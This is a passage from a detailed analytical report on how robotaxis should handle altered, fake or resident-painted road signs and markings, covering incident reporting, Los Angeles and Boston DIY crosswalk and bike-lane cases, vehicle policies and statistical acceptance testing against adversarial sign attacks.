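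The third step has less support. In Waymo's patent, Silver and colleagues describe a vehicle that may stop for a mapped sign it cannot detect, which covers one of the five cases. The cost threshold is standard decision theory, but no regulator has adopted it for road signs. The fourth step is based on experiments by Burbano and colleagues, and the British draft has no equivalent.

With this order, a vehicle would keep to the old speed limit, stop where the map shows a stop sign, and not follow a line out of its mapped lane without evidence of roadworks. It would turn round at a false closure if it could do so safely, and wait and call for help if ringed by cones. It would still respond wrongly if somebody stole a stop sign that was not on the map, or if a crew shifted a lane and left no cones, workers or record of the change. The proposal also needs testing, because it may work badly in situations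 other than these five.

### Reporting the site

A report can protect the next vehicle even if the first one responded badly. It should include the location and time, the images, what the map showed and what the vehicle did. The company can then warn its fleet within minutes, and the road authority can inspect and repair the sign.

As with the signs themselves, a fleet warning should need less evidence to make vehicles more cautious than to make them less cautious. A warning that a stop sign may be missing can make other vehicles slow down at once. If a stop sign is reported as false, the fleet as a whole should keep obeying it until the road authority confirms that it never approved the sign. Warnings should also expire, or a closure that lasted one afternoon could divert robotaxis for months.

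Under the European rules, manufacturers report safety data to the authorities that approve vehicles. Those authorities can require better software but do not repair signs, so a defaced sign may stay up if nobody tells the local council. Companies could report these signs directly to the council at little cost, although a small town might struggle with thousands of automatic messages about dirty or slightly crooked signs. Companies should send only cases that several vehicles or a human reviewer has confirmed, unless the danger is immediate.

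Some dangerous responses may not appear in official reports. The draft UN rules require a report when a vehicle fails to reach a safe stopped state when it needs to. In a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International reasons that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that stops successfully in an unsafe place. If a false sign made a robotaxi stop in a freeway lane without causing a crash, the stop might therefore go unreported. Regulators would learn more about altered signs if companies had to report those stops too.

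## Streets repainted by residents to make them safer

A vehicle should treat a crosswalk painted by residents as evidence that people will cross there. At most California street corners, it must yield to pedestrians even without a painted crosswalk. Home-made bike lanes and "road closed" signs are harder to handle, because obeying the lanes can move a vehicle towards oncoming traffic and obeying the signs can let a few households close a public street.

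### Crosswalks in Los Angeles

In May 2025, law student Jonathan Hale and other volunteers began painting yellow-striped crosswalks at the corners around Stoner Park in Los Angeles. Neighbours told him they had asked the city for crosswalks several times. The city's transportation department said it had received no such request, according to the Los Angeles Times. The department erased the crosswalks two months later, saying they did not meet accessibility requirements.

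The mayor's office then announced that the city would permanently restore the crosswalks as official ones without waiting for the accessibility work, according to KFI AM 640's *After Removing Residents' DIY Sidewalks, The City Repaints Them* (2025). The city had removed the unofficial crosswalks earlier that summer.

Hale later founded People's Vision Zero, named after the city's plan to eliminate traffic deaths by 2025. Deaths instead rose from 186 in 2015 to 290 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA law student and his activist group paint dangerous L.A. crosswalks* (2026). The group has about 150 volunteers and has painted at roughly 18 locations, some of them sites of fatal collisions.

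In December 2025, police arrested Hale in Westwood after the volunteers had finished two of four crosswalks at an intersection. The call to police described "a fake crosswalk pretending to be city workers", according to LAist's *LA police arrest street safety activist for painting DIY crosswalk in Westwood*. Hale had emailed the mayor's office beforehand and said on posted flyers that the work was unofficial. Police cited him for misdemeanour vandalism, but the case was dismissed in January 2026.

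In September 2026, a hit-and-run driver killed 16-year-old Hernan Martinez at an intersection in the Hyde Park neighbourhood, and the group's volunteers painted another crosswalk there the following Sunday. CBS News' *Volunteers paint crosswalk at South LA intersection where teen was killed* reports that Hale had offered to hold off if the city committed to physical changes by the end of the year. A week earlier, about 40 volunteers in yellow construction vests had painted thick white crosswalks at another corner in under two hours. A passing robotaxi would have recorded what looked like a road crew at work, so the presence of a crew is weaker evidence than it seems that new markings are official.

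It is also hard to tell from the finished paint who made it. Streetsblog LA's *Eyes on the street do it yourself crosswalks in East Hollywood* (2022) showed photographs of an earlier home-made crosswalk and asked readers whether they could tell it from the city's. By 2023 there had been at least six such projects in Los Angeles. The city had removed many of them and made some permanent, according to Planetizen.

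Volunteers may get a legal way to repaint crosswalks. Planetizen's *LA residents may be allowed to paint their own crosswalks* (2026) reported that Councilwoman Katy Yaroslavsky proposed in November 2026 that the city study a pilot programme for volunteer painters, and that Hale said his group would stop painting while it waited for the result. According to El Comercio's *Los Ángeles evalúa que voluntarios repinten cruces peatonales*, volunteers could repaint crosswalks the city has already approved but could not add new ones. The council had not yet voted on the proposal.

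### Tape, red kerbs and a freeway sign

A truck killed Louisa Gag, a cycling advocate and city transportation planner, at Tremont and Parker streets in Boston in July 2026. Around the end of August, somebody marked bike lanes there with green and white duct tape. The lanes looked official at first glance, according to Boston 25 News' *‘If Wu won’t, we will’*. A cyclist later came across them and added red tape, the only colour he had.

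City Councilor Erin Murphy said the tape may have caused confusion that contributed to a scooter rider being struck. That is possible, but CBS News' *Unauthorized bike lane installed at Boston intersection where cyclist died in July* gives no witness account or police finding to support it. The intersection was already dangerous without the tape, so a collision there is weak evidence against the tape. CBS News' *Boston to install bike lanes in area where cycling advocate Louisa Gag* reported that in October the city was preparing to build its own bike lanes, with parked cars between cyclists and traffic.

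In Sacramento, somebody painted kerbs red near crosswalks to mark them as no-parking zones. Parking there was illegal under a state law that bans it within 20 feet of a crosswalk, but the city still covered the red paint with grey. CBS News' *Someone is painting illegal red curbs in Sacramento* reports that drivers could get a ticket there whatever the colour of the kerb. A robotaxi that parked there would have broken the law, whether it dismissed the red paint as unofficial or took the grey paint as permission. It would do better to measure its distance from the crosswalk.

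Derek Cameron did something similar in the Canadian city of Saskatoon, where cars were parking right up to a crosswalk despite a by-law against it. He painted lines on the road to keep the space clear. The city removed them and said it would bill those responsible for the full cost, according to Global News.

Anthony Cardenas got a harsher response in Vallejo, California, where he spray-painted a crosswalk at a busy intersection. Police jailed him on suspicion of felony vandalism, with bail set at $15,000. The state painted over the crosswalk the same day, and police cadets kept pedestrians from using it, according to the ABA Journal's *Man accused of painting a crosswalk at a busy intersection is jailed*. The authorities evidently expected people to trust the paint, even though it was only hours old.

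The artist Richard Ankrom had more success with a freeway sign. He kept getting lost on the way to Interstate 5 in Los Angeles, so he made a "North 5" panel to the state's specifications and, wearing a hard hat and an orange vest, fixed it to an overhead sign. Nobody noticed for nine months. The Los Angeles Times' *In Artist's Freeway Prank, Form Followed Function* reports that state officials conceded the panel could help drivers, left it up and planned no charges. It stayed until the state replaced signs along the freeway in 2009, according to The LAnd's *Sign From Above*. The panel was unauthorised but accurate, and a robotaxi that plans its route from a map could have ignored it without any problem.

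None of these news reports mentions a robotaxi encountering the markings. Waymo carries passengers in Los Angeles, so its vehicles may well have driven over some of the crosswalks without incident. The most similar recorded case is the toy sign in Atlanta, which residents put up to keep Waymos out rather than to slow drivers down.

### Whether the markings prevent crashes

Most of the evidence about residents' own markings is anecdotal. In *LA residents tried painting their own crosswalks*, a resident near Stoner Park told FOX 11 that the paint changed how people drove even when nobody was crossing. Cameron said that drivers in Saskatoon stopped parking in the space he had marked and slowed down sooner.

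There is better data on asphalt art (murals and coloured patterns painted on crosswalks and intersections). The *Asphalt Art Safety Study* (2022), carried out by the transportation firm Sam Schwartz for Bloomberg Philanthropies, compared crashes before and after the painting at 17 sites in five states. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users fell by 50%, crashes causing injury by 37% and all crashes by 17%. The projects were apparently all authorised, so the study does not directly test what happens when residents choose the place and the design.

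The 50% figure is also fragile because it is based on just 19 crashes, 13 before the painting and six after. One Brooklyn intersection had six of the crashes before the painting and one of those after. That intersection also got new turn restrictions, and one of the roads leading into it closed, so the art may have had little to do with the improvement. Without that intersection, the fall shrinks from 50% to about 8%. The study also reports a second calculation, which pools all the crashes and months instead of averaging the sites. With that method, leaving out the intersection turns the fall into a rise of about 8%.

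Nine of the sites had art only in the crosswalk, which makes them the most similar to the Los Angeles crossings. At these nine sites, crashes involving vulnerable road users rose by 8% and total crashes by 1%, while injury crashes fell by 31%. The numbers are too small to show whether crosswalk art helps or harms pedestrians.

Sam Schwartz also filmed drivers and pedestrians at five intersections. Drivers yielded immediately 27% more often after the painting, and the share of crossings with a conflict between a pedestrian and a driver fell by 25%. These results are more convincing than the crash figures because a few hours of video capture far more crossings than there are crashes in several years of records. However, drivers may yield less often as they get used to the art.

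The corners that People's Vision Zero paints would be hard to evaluate in the same way. The group chooses some of them because somebody recently died there. Deaths at any one corner are rare, so several years would usually pass without another death whether or not anyone painted it.

Older research is a reason for caution about crosswalk paint in general. The City of Fairfield, California, cites research going back to a 1970s San Diego study, which found about six pedestrian collisions in marked crosswalks for every one in unmarked crosswalks. Much of the difference arose because more people use marked crosswalks, but the ratio was still about two to one after adjusting for this. The problem was worst on streets with more than three lanes. Cities may also paint crosswalks where crossing is already most dangerous, which would make marked crosswalks look worse than they are. Sacramento County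 Department of Transportation's *Crosswalks* concludes only that marked crosswalks are not necessarily safer.

Paint probably attracts people to a street, and it may make some of them less careful. An automated vehicle that sees new paint should therefore expect more pedestrians and should not count on them to watch for traffic.

### The case for uniform markings

The Los Angeles mayor's office told Hale that all road markings must follow local, state and federal standards "to ensure consistency and minimize risk". Yaroslavsky's office raised the city's liability and access for disabled people. The access concern is serious because volunteers painting a crosswalk in two hours can't also build a ramp, and a crosswalk that ends at a kerb without one can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

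Uniformity also applies to where markings go. The City of Irvine describes it as treating similar situations the same way, as well as using the same colours and dimensions. If only active neighbourhoods paint their dangerous corners, drivers may take less care at dangerous corners elsewhere.

In July 2025, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy launched SAFE ROADS, a national campaign for uniformity on main roads other than freeways. He asked every governor to keep intersections and crosswalks free of political messages and artwork. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy to Governors* (2025) lists making roads easier for pedestrians, drivers and automated vehicles to navigate among the campaign's goals. In a follow-up letter, Duffy (2026) said that all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had responded, naming almost 4,300 stretches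 of road and intersections for improvement. A few states had also issued guidance on distractions.

Critics doubt that artwork is the problem. Streetsblog USA's *Removing 'Rainbow Crosswalks' Won't Make America's Arterials Safer* describes a rainbow crosswalk in Orlando, beside the memorial to the Pulse nightclub shooting. Neither Duffy nor Florida's transportation department gave concrete evidence that it was dangerous. The city lists the five-lane avenue nearby among its most dangerous roads, yet many intersections on that avenue have no marked crosswalk. This is a fair criticism of the campaign's priorities, but the article also relies on the 50% figure from the asphalt-art study, which is much weaker support than it appears.

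The argument about automated vehicles predates the campaign. Streetsblog USA's *Study asphalt art decreases vulnerable road user crashes by 50 percent* (2022) mentions the claim that automated vehicles struggle to recognise artistic crosswalks as places where people walk. Mike Flynn of Sam Schwartz replied that vehicles should be designed around streets rather than the reverse. He was more concerned about pedestrians with poor eyesight, who may have trouble following a crosswalk that isn't bright white.

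Flynn is mostly right about robotaxis. They already have to handle worn, dirty and half-covered crosswalks, so one that can recognise only a clean standard pattern is not ready for a city. Uniform markings would still make recognition easier, but that matters little for the white crosswalks in Los Angeles, which look enough like official ones that software would probably recognise them. The authorities' objection is about who chose the locations and whether they are suitable.

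### Crosswalk law in California

Many crosswalks in California have no paint. Under the state's vehicle code, published by FindLaw, a crosswalk exists wherever the lines of the sidewalks would continue across an intersection of roads that meet at roughly right angles. The code makes exceptions for alleys and for places where local authorities have put up signs forbidding crossing.

Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21950* requires drivers to yield to pedestrians in marked crosswalks and in unmarked crosswalks at intersections. Drivers approaching a pedestrian in either kind must take all due care and slow down as necessary. So when residents paint a crosswalk at an ordinary corner, they are usually making an existing duty to yield visible to drivers who have forgotten it or never knew about it.

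Paint in the middle of a block could change who has the right of way, because no unmarked crosswalk exists there. The definition of a crosswalk also covers any part of a road "distinctly indicated for pedestrian crossing by lines or other markings", and it doesn't specify who must make them. A pedestrian could argue that residents' paint is enough to create a crosswalk, and a court might presume that a public authority had approved it. A driver could reply that the state bans unofficial markings, so they should not create a right of way.

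If the driver is right, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21954* requires the pedestrian to yield to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, though the driver must still take due care. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2147 analysis* explains that between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals, people may cross only in a crosswalk, so somebody who trusted the paint could be crossing illegally without knowing it.

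### Four policies for a vehicle

A vehicle could obey residents' markings as if they were official, ignore them, treat them as evidence of where people will walk or ride, or wait until the authority adopts or removes them.

The authority's decision on a marking should determine what goes on the stored map, but the vehicle needs another policy until then. A home-made bike lane on Fletcher Drive in Los Angeles lasted less than a week in 2008, the first Stoner Park crosswalks lasted about two months, and Ankrom's sign lasted roughly eight years. If the vehicle follows its old map during such a period, waiting for a decision has the same effect as ignoring the marking.

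The table compares the remaining choices.

| Marking | Obey as official | Ignore, or wait for the city | Treat as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner crosswalk | Yields to people crossing | Yields only if the software recognises unmarked crosswalks | Slows early and yields |
| Mid-block crosswalk | Yields to people crossing | May expect pedestrians to wait | Slows early and yields to anyone who starts to cross |
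| Taped bike lane | Keeps out of it, even if that means crossing the centre line | Drives through it as before | Keeps out where there is room, and otherwise follows riders slowly |
| Home-made "road closed" sign | Turns back, even with a passenger who lives there | Drives in at normal speed | Takes another route, or enters at walking pace if it has to |

**The corner crosswalk** is the easiest case. The vehicle has to yield to pedestrians with or without the paint, so it doesn't need to know whether the city approved the paint. The paint is still useful because it suggests that someone may step out. A vehicle that needs 9 metres to stop from 25 mph would hit a person who stepped out 8 metres ahead, but from 15 mph it needs only about 3 metres. Driving the last 30 metres before the crosswalk at 15 mph instead of 25 adds less than two seconds.

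Slowing down here fits the rule that an unconfirmed change may make the vehicle more cautious but not less. The rule also means that paint across one side of an intersection should not make the vehicle less careful on the other three, where people have the same right to cross.

A robotaxi that already follows the law probably needs the paint less than human drivers do. The crosswalk in Hyde Park was a response to drivers who, neighbours said, often sped and ran the stop signs.

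Ignoring the paint is much more dangerous when residents have painted a mid-block crosswalk. A vehicle that relies on its map might predict that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait, because the map shows no crosswalk and pedestrians must normally yield there. But the pedestrian sees a crosswalk and expects the vehicle to stop. The vehicle should base its prediction on what the pedestrian can see, whoever has the legal right of way.

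Treating the paint as official is safer, but it can endanger pedestrians on a wide road. If a robotaxi stops in the right-hand lane for a person waiting on the kerb, that person may start to cross, and a driver in the next lane whose view the robotaxi is blocking may not stop. The vehicle must always stop for somebody already in its path. But when the person is still waiting and there is fast traffic in the next lane, slowing down and leaving them a clear view may be better than stopping early and appearing to invite them across.

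**A taped bike lane** can take up space that a vehicle needs. If residents tape off 1.2 metres of a 3.6-metre traffic lane, a car that is 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors has 15 cm on either side. A vehicle that treated the tape as a solid official line would have to drive very precisely, stop, or cross the centre line towards oncoming traffic. Crossing would be the worst option, and the tape is far too little evidence to justify it.

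Ignoring the tape is also unsafe, since a cyclist may now ride there and expect cars to keep out. The vehicle should look for riders, leave the strip clear if the lane is wide enough, and otherwise stay behind any rider. When nobody is riding nearby, it can drive slowly over the edge of the tape. It should also expect riders to leave the strip, because tape comes loose and parked cars may block the way. In Boston, a second person changed the markings within weeks, so even a report another vehicle made that morning could be out of date.

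**A home-made "road closed" sign** affects more people than the other markings. Residents might put one up so that children can play in the street, or because they are tired of through traffic. A vehicle that ignores the sign could drive into a group of children, but obeying it lets a few households close a public street and push its traffic onto their neighbours' street. If a fleet makes 200 trips a day on that street and each detour adds 45 seconds, the sign adds two and a half hours of robotaxi traffic a day to other streets.

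For a single trip, the detour is usually better, because it adds little to the journey and the vehicle can't see what is past the sign. If a passenger lives on the street, the vehicle has a good reason to enter, but only at walking pace and only if the way is clear. Once the city confirms that the closure isn't genuine, the fleet can use the street again but should still drive slowly wherever people are in the road. An official closure needs no exception for residents, so the vehicle should be more willing to drive past a hand-painted board than past barricades with a road crew behind them.

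Treating the markings as evidence is therefore the best general policy. Its main weakness is that "evidence" is vague, so an engineer has to decide how much a vehicle should slow for a faint stripe or a single strip of tape. Treating a painted crosswalk as official is simpler to program and test, and at a corner it gives almost the same result.

### Motive and use

A vehicle can't detect why residents repainted a street, and they often have more than one reason. Hale has described his group's crosswalks as both a protest and a way to make streets safer, and the one in Hyde Park was also a memorial.

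Good intentions also don't guarantee good design, and neither does official approval. The residents who taped the Boston intersection wanted to protect cyclists, but the tape may still have confused people. Elsewhere in Boston, the city began removing a bike lane within months of installing it, after residents said that an ambulance could not pull up outside a building for older people, according to Boston 25 News' *Why a newly installed bike lane in South Boston is already being torn out*. A robotaxi should watch how a marking affects traffic, whoever made it.

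The strongest argument for considering motive is that it helps to predict whether people will use the marking. Residents who paint a crosswalk outside a park will probably walk across it, and so will their children. A prankster who paints one on an empty industrial road may be the only person who ever does. But a fleet can measure use directly. Suppose vehicles see somebody crossing or waiting on one in ten passes at ordinary marked crosswalks, and the company gives that starting figure the weight of 20 passes. If the fleet then makes *n* passes at a new crosswalk and sees people on *k* of them, its estimate becomes

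(2 + k) / (20 + n)

After 180 passes with nobody there, the estimate falls from 10% to 1%. If people are there on 30 of the 180 passes, it rises to 16% instead. The prankster's crosswalk soon has little effect on how the vehicles drive, the one outside the park has more, and nobody has to judge the painters. The company should keep separate counts for different times of day, because a crosswalk near a school can be empty for most of the day and crowded at three o'clock. The vehicle must still yield to any person it detects, however low the estimate falls.

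The painters' motive matters more after the vehicle has passed. If residents are worried about speeding, the company can tell the city and check whether its own vehicles are part of the problem. If somebody is painting lines to cause crashes, the company should call the police.

Residents could learn to control robotaxis with paint. Hale spent about $200 on the paint for Stoner Park, which is cheap if it slows every automated vehicle that passes. Neighbourhoods with more free time and money could end up with calmer streets, while traffic elsewhere stayed as fast. This risk seems tolerable for crosswalks, since the vehicles lose only a second or two and should be careful at corners anyway. The same risk would be a much better reason to limit how long a fleet obeys a home-made closure.

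The pedestrian counts could also help a city decide which crosswalks to adopt. At Stoner Park, neighbours and the transportation department disagreed even about whether anyone had asked for one. The city would have learned more from counting how many people crossed at each corner, and how often drivers failed to yield to them, than from its log of requests.

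## Testing whether a vehicle handles altered signs and markings

An assessor deciding whether to accept a vehicle should test it on both genuine and false signs and markings, and score how it drives rather than how its software labels each sign. If the vehicle makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. This result is weak evidence that the vehicle can withstand an attacker, who can keep searching for a sign that causes a failure.

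### Pairs of genuine and false devices

Each altered or false device in a test needs a genuine counterpart of the same kind. If the test had only genuine stop signs, a vehicle that stops for anything red would pass, and if it had only fakes, so would a vehicle that ignores everything missing from its stored map. The responses in this table follow the order of priorities proposed earlier.

| Altered or false device | Genuine partner | Right response to the altered or false device | Right response to the partner |
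|---|---|---|---|
| Official stop sign with misleading stickers | The same sign without stickers | Stops | Stops |
| Logo that software reads as a stop sign | New stop sign missing from the map | Drives on without braking | Stops |
| Speed limit sign changed from 30 to 80 | Limit that the city has just raised | Keeps to 30 | Adopts the new limit once a record confirms it |
| Stolen stop sign | Stop sign that the city has removed | Stops, if the sign is on the map | Drives on with care once a record confirms it |
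| Cones across an open street | Cones around a road crew | Turns back or calls for help | Stays out |
| False line into the oncoming lane | Temporary line that shifts traffic across the centre | Stays in its lane | Follows the shift |
| Crosswalk painted by residents | Official crosswalk | Slows and yields | Slows and yields |

For the neighbour's stop sign, the assessor can use the same steel sign in both trials and change only the road authority's record. On a quiet street, the vehicle should stop both times. The assessor should still record stopping for the neighbour's sign as a false acceptance, but should not reject the vehicle for it.

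The sign with misleading stickers needs a second control sign, with plain stickers of the same size in the same places. If the vehicle misses both stickered signs, it has trouble with partly covered signs in general, and the misleading pattern may have had no additional effect.

A test track also needs its own stored map and official records. Without them, every sign on the track is new to the vehicle, and the assessor can't test what happens when the camera's reading doesn't match the map.

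The assessor should vary the speed, the light and the distance at which the device comes into view. Four speeds, four kinds of light and three distances give 672 combinations for the 14 devices in the table. Drawing combinations at random is better than repeating a few convenient ones, and the manufacturer should not learn which combinations the assessor has drawn until it has frozen the software.

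### From a misread image to a driving failure

A vehicle takes many images of a sign as it approaches, and one misread image rarely changes what it does. The four-car study by Wang and colleagues includes two formulas that convert an attack's success on single images into its success over a whole approach, for a car that remembers signs:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

SysHA is the probability that an attack hides a real sign, and SysAA is the probability that it makes the car register a false one. The distance *d* over which the car can normally detect the sign is split into *n* equal bands, and fᵢ is the attack's success rate on images from band *i*. The car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to detect and store a sign, so the exponent is the number of times it can do so in each band.

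Under these formulas, a test's result depends heavily on the vehicle's speed. Suppose stickers hide a sign in 80% of images at every distance, *d* is 30 metres and *t* is half a second. The stickers then hide the sign on about 43% of approaches at 35 mph, but on only about 0.25% at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop test.

Scores for single images can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues compared a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper. The hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack on single images, but over a whole approach it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack.

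These formulas predict what the car displays, but a robotaxi also has to brake in time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs would keep a car from stopping when it should. They filmed full-size altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then used those detection rates in a simulator, where a complete driving system approached a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

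The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of images, yet the simulated vehicle never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed, nor did it under any of the other attacks. The software always registered the sign while the vehicle still had room to brake. At 30 mph the vehicle needed about 15 metres to brake, and under one attack the detector found the sign in 90.4% of images taken 15 to 20 metres away.

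The 71.2% figure also shows why an unaltered sign is needed for comparison. That detector missed an unaltered stop sign in an average of about 66% of images over the same distances, because it could not detect one from beyond 20 metres. An assessor who tested only the altered sign would blame the stickers for all the misses, although most would have happened without them.

A test also has to run in a closed loop, where each movement of the vehicle affects the next image, rather than in an open loop, which uses recordings. *AD²* lists earlier attacks on complete driving systems, including one evaluated on recordings and one in a closed loop without other traffic. The paper's own simulated tests include traffic, and its driving score combines traffic violations with the share of the route completed.

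An assessor should score violations and route completion separately, because a vehicle that waits behind false cones for an hour commits no violation, and one that drives through a real closure may still complete its route.

Tests should measure what the vehicle does as well as what it plans, because a plan to avoid danger can still end in a collision. This happened to one system in *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), which tests end-to-end systems against aggressive simulated cars. For each run, the assessor should record where the vehicle stopped, how hard it braked, how far it left its lane, how close it came to other road users and whether it asked for help. The classifier's output can help explain why a run failed.

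### How many trials are enough

If a vehicle fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Example |
|---|---|---|
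| 3 | 63% | One attack on one sign and car in the four-car study |
| 10 | 26% | One attack at one speed in the stop-line simulation |
| 30 | 9.5% | That attack at all three speeds |
| 300 | 1% | A reasonable minimum for one kind of device |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Feasible mainly in simulation or with fleet data |

If the vehicle fails once, it needs about 475 trials to support the same 1% bound, and after two failures it needs about 630. The assessor should fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if the manufacturer may take the test ten times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%. Requiring 300 trials without a failure would also reject a vehicle with a true failure rate of only 0.1% about a quarter of the time.

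The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs past the same sign are not. In the four-car study, every combination of attack, sign and car gave the same result on all three runs. If 300 trials consist of ten runs past each of 30 signs, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the bound would then be closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Using 300 different signs or settings once each is better.

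Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for 42 runs because they had to change the signs by hand and drive back to the start each time. At that pace, 300 runs would take at least 14 hours. They did not attempt many more runs because changing light would have made the results hard to compare. In an acceptance test, changing light is useful, as long as the assessor records it and tests both members of each pair under similar conditions.

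A 1% failure rate would be far too high for ordinary stop signs, since a robotaxi that passed 100 a day would run about one a day. It may be too high even for rarer cases, such as genuine stop signs that are missing from the map. On the earlier illustrative figures, about 1 corner in 10,000 has such a sign, so a fleet that passed 20 million corners a week and failed at 1% of these signs would run about 20 a week. A company with a large fleet needs to complete at least the 300 trials before deployment and keep measuring the failure rate afterwards.

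### Searching for the weak case

The 1% bound applies only to signs and conditions like those in the test, whereas an attacker would look for signs that the vehicle mishandles. If 1% of possible sticker designs would make a vehicle run a stop sign, an attacker who tries 300 random designs on a copy of the software has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then use that design repeatedly.

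In a simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, for example, the published attacks produced no violations. The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks at each distance and where the vehicle has to start braking, and the violation rate rose by around 70%. This showed that the vehicle had passed the earlier tests because the attacks were weak.

The assessor therefore needs a second kind of test, in which an independent team gets a copy of the system and a fixed budget, and tries to cause a dangerous response. The useful results are how much effort the team needed and how reliably its best attack worked. If the team finds no attack that works in three months, that is evidence that attacks are difficult, but the assessor can't convert it into a failure rate.

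Real attackers have less access to a vehicle's internals than the assessor does, especially for robotaxis, which people can't simply buy. But designs that fool one system sometimes fool another, and software can leak. The assessor can run the search twice, with and without access to the internals, and give more weight to an attack that works without it.

After the manufacturer fixes a weakness, the team should search for new attacks as well as repeat the old one. The same applies to accidental failures. California's DMV wants proof that Waymo has corrected its response to freeway closures, and replaying the closures its vehicles entered would not show how the vehicles handle a new layout.

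### Simulation, track and public road

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of dangerous trials. Testers can place a simulated oncoming truck beside a false lane line, or a simulated child behind a false closure, without risk to anyone. But even a million simulated trials bound the failure rate only in the simulator, and the rate on real roads may differ.

The stop-line simulation used perception data from real signs in sunlight, but it dropped each detection independently at random. Although reasonable, this simplification can hide the danger of repeated misses. With a 60% chance of a miss, ten misses in a row happen only about 0.6% of the time. If glare or a sticker causes one miss and keeps affecting the next images, ten in a row could be far more common, and a vehicle might reach the stop line without ever registering the sign.

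The assessor can check a simulator by repeating perhaps 50 of its scenarios on a track and comparing the vehicle's behaviour in both, including in the runs that fail. If the simulator predicts a gentle stop and the real vehicle brakes hard, the simulated results for that kind of device should not count.

**A closed track** lets the assessor test the real cameras and brakes in real weather, and legally put up false signs. But it has few distractions and little of the traffic whose behaviour might help or mislead the vehicle. Safety limits can also keep speeds too low, as on the parking roof. The cones and markings on a track are usually in good condition, so the assessor should add worn signs and faded markings.

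**Public roads** are the best place to measure how often a vehicle rejects genuine signs, because they have the variety that a track lacks. They are less suited to testing false signs, which are illegal and dangerous to put up there and too rare to wait for. Under the earlier assumptions, the fleet that passes 20 million corners a week would encounter 300 new genuine stop signs in about a day, but would need roughly a year to encounter 300 false ones. Many of the encounters with false signs would involve the same few signs.

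The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the true test of automated driving will be operational experience. That is probably right for ordinary driving, but a year without an incident caused by a false sign may only mean that nobody tried to deceive the vehicles with one.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera misreading a worn sign. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that mainly means people using the vehicle wrongly, so a stranger altering a sign fits the category poorly. Deliberate attacks belong under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, under which manufacturers identify threats, assess the risks and decide how to treat them. Both standards set out processes for engineers, but neither specifies a pass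 mark for handling altered signs.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers should consider, and Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in it.

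Most of the listed threats concern a vehicle's data and communications. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises a British proposal to revise the list, which covers false messages, malicious code, denial of service and unauthorised access, but does not mention altered signs. Stickers on a stop sign don't involve any message or change to code, so a manufacturer might hold a valid certificate without having tested how its vehicles respond to them. The assessor should ask to see where the manufacturer's own threat analysis covers altered signs and what tests followed.

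The new UNECE rules on automated driving are closer to what an assessor needs. They require virtual, track and real-world testing, and UN News reports that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers nominal, critical and failure situations, as well as confirmatory testing. The summary doesn't mention altered signs, but an assessor could reasonably treat a false line leading into oncoming traffic as a critical situation.

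Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft rules set no single performance threshold. A manufacturer could therefore choose its own definition of success for altered signs, so the assessor should agree on the definition before seeing any results.

### An acceptance list

Combined accuracy on genuine and false signs is a misleading basis for a decision. Suppose two vehicles each face 300 genuine and 300 false stop signs, and each makes 30 mistakes, so both score 95%. The first obeys 30 false signs, and the second runs 30 genuine ones. On a road with 350 genuine new signs for every false one, the first vehicle would make about one mistake in 3,500 encounters and the second about one in ten.

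The assessor should therefore accept the vehicle only if the results meet all of these conditions:

1. **False rejection of genuine devices:** no failures in 300 varied trials for each kind of device, including new stop signs, closures and temporary lane lines.
2. **False rejection of altered official signs:** no failures in 300 varied trials with stickers, dirt or misleading light, reported separately from clean signs.
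3. **Dangerous false acceptance:** in 300 varied trials for each kind of false device, no unsafe speed increase, hard braking in traffic, needless stop in a freeway lane or move towards oncoming vehicles.
4. **False acceptance that only causes delay:** a rate and an average delay below limits set in advance, with a call for help whenever the vehicle is trapped.
5. **Removed signs:** separate results for signs on the map and signs missing from it, because the vehicle has much less evidence in the second case.
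6. **Resident-made markings:** the vehicle yields to every pedestrian who is crossing, whether or not the city painted the crosswalk.
7. **Deliberate search:** an independent team finds no repeatable way to cause a dangerous response within the agreed budget.
8. **Evidence from simulation:** matching track runs produce the same behaviour, and the manufacturer reports every run, including those it considers invalid.
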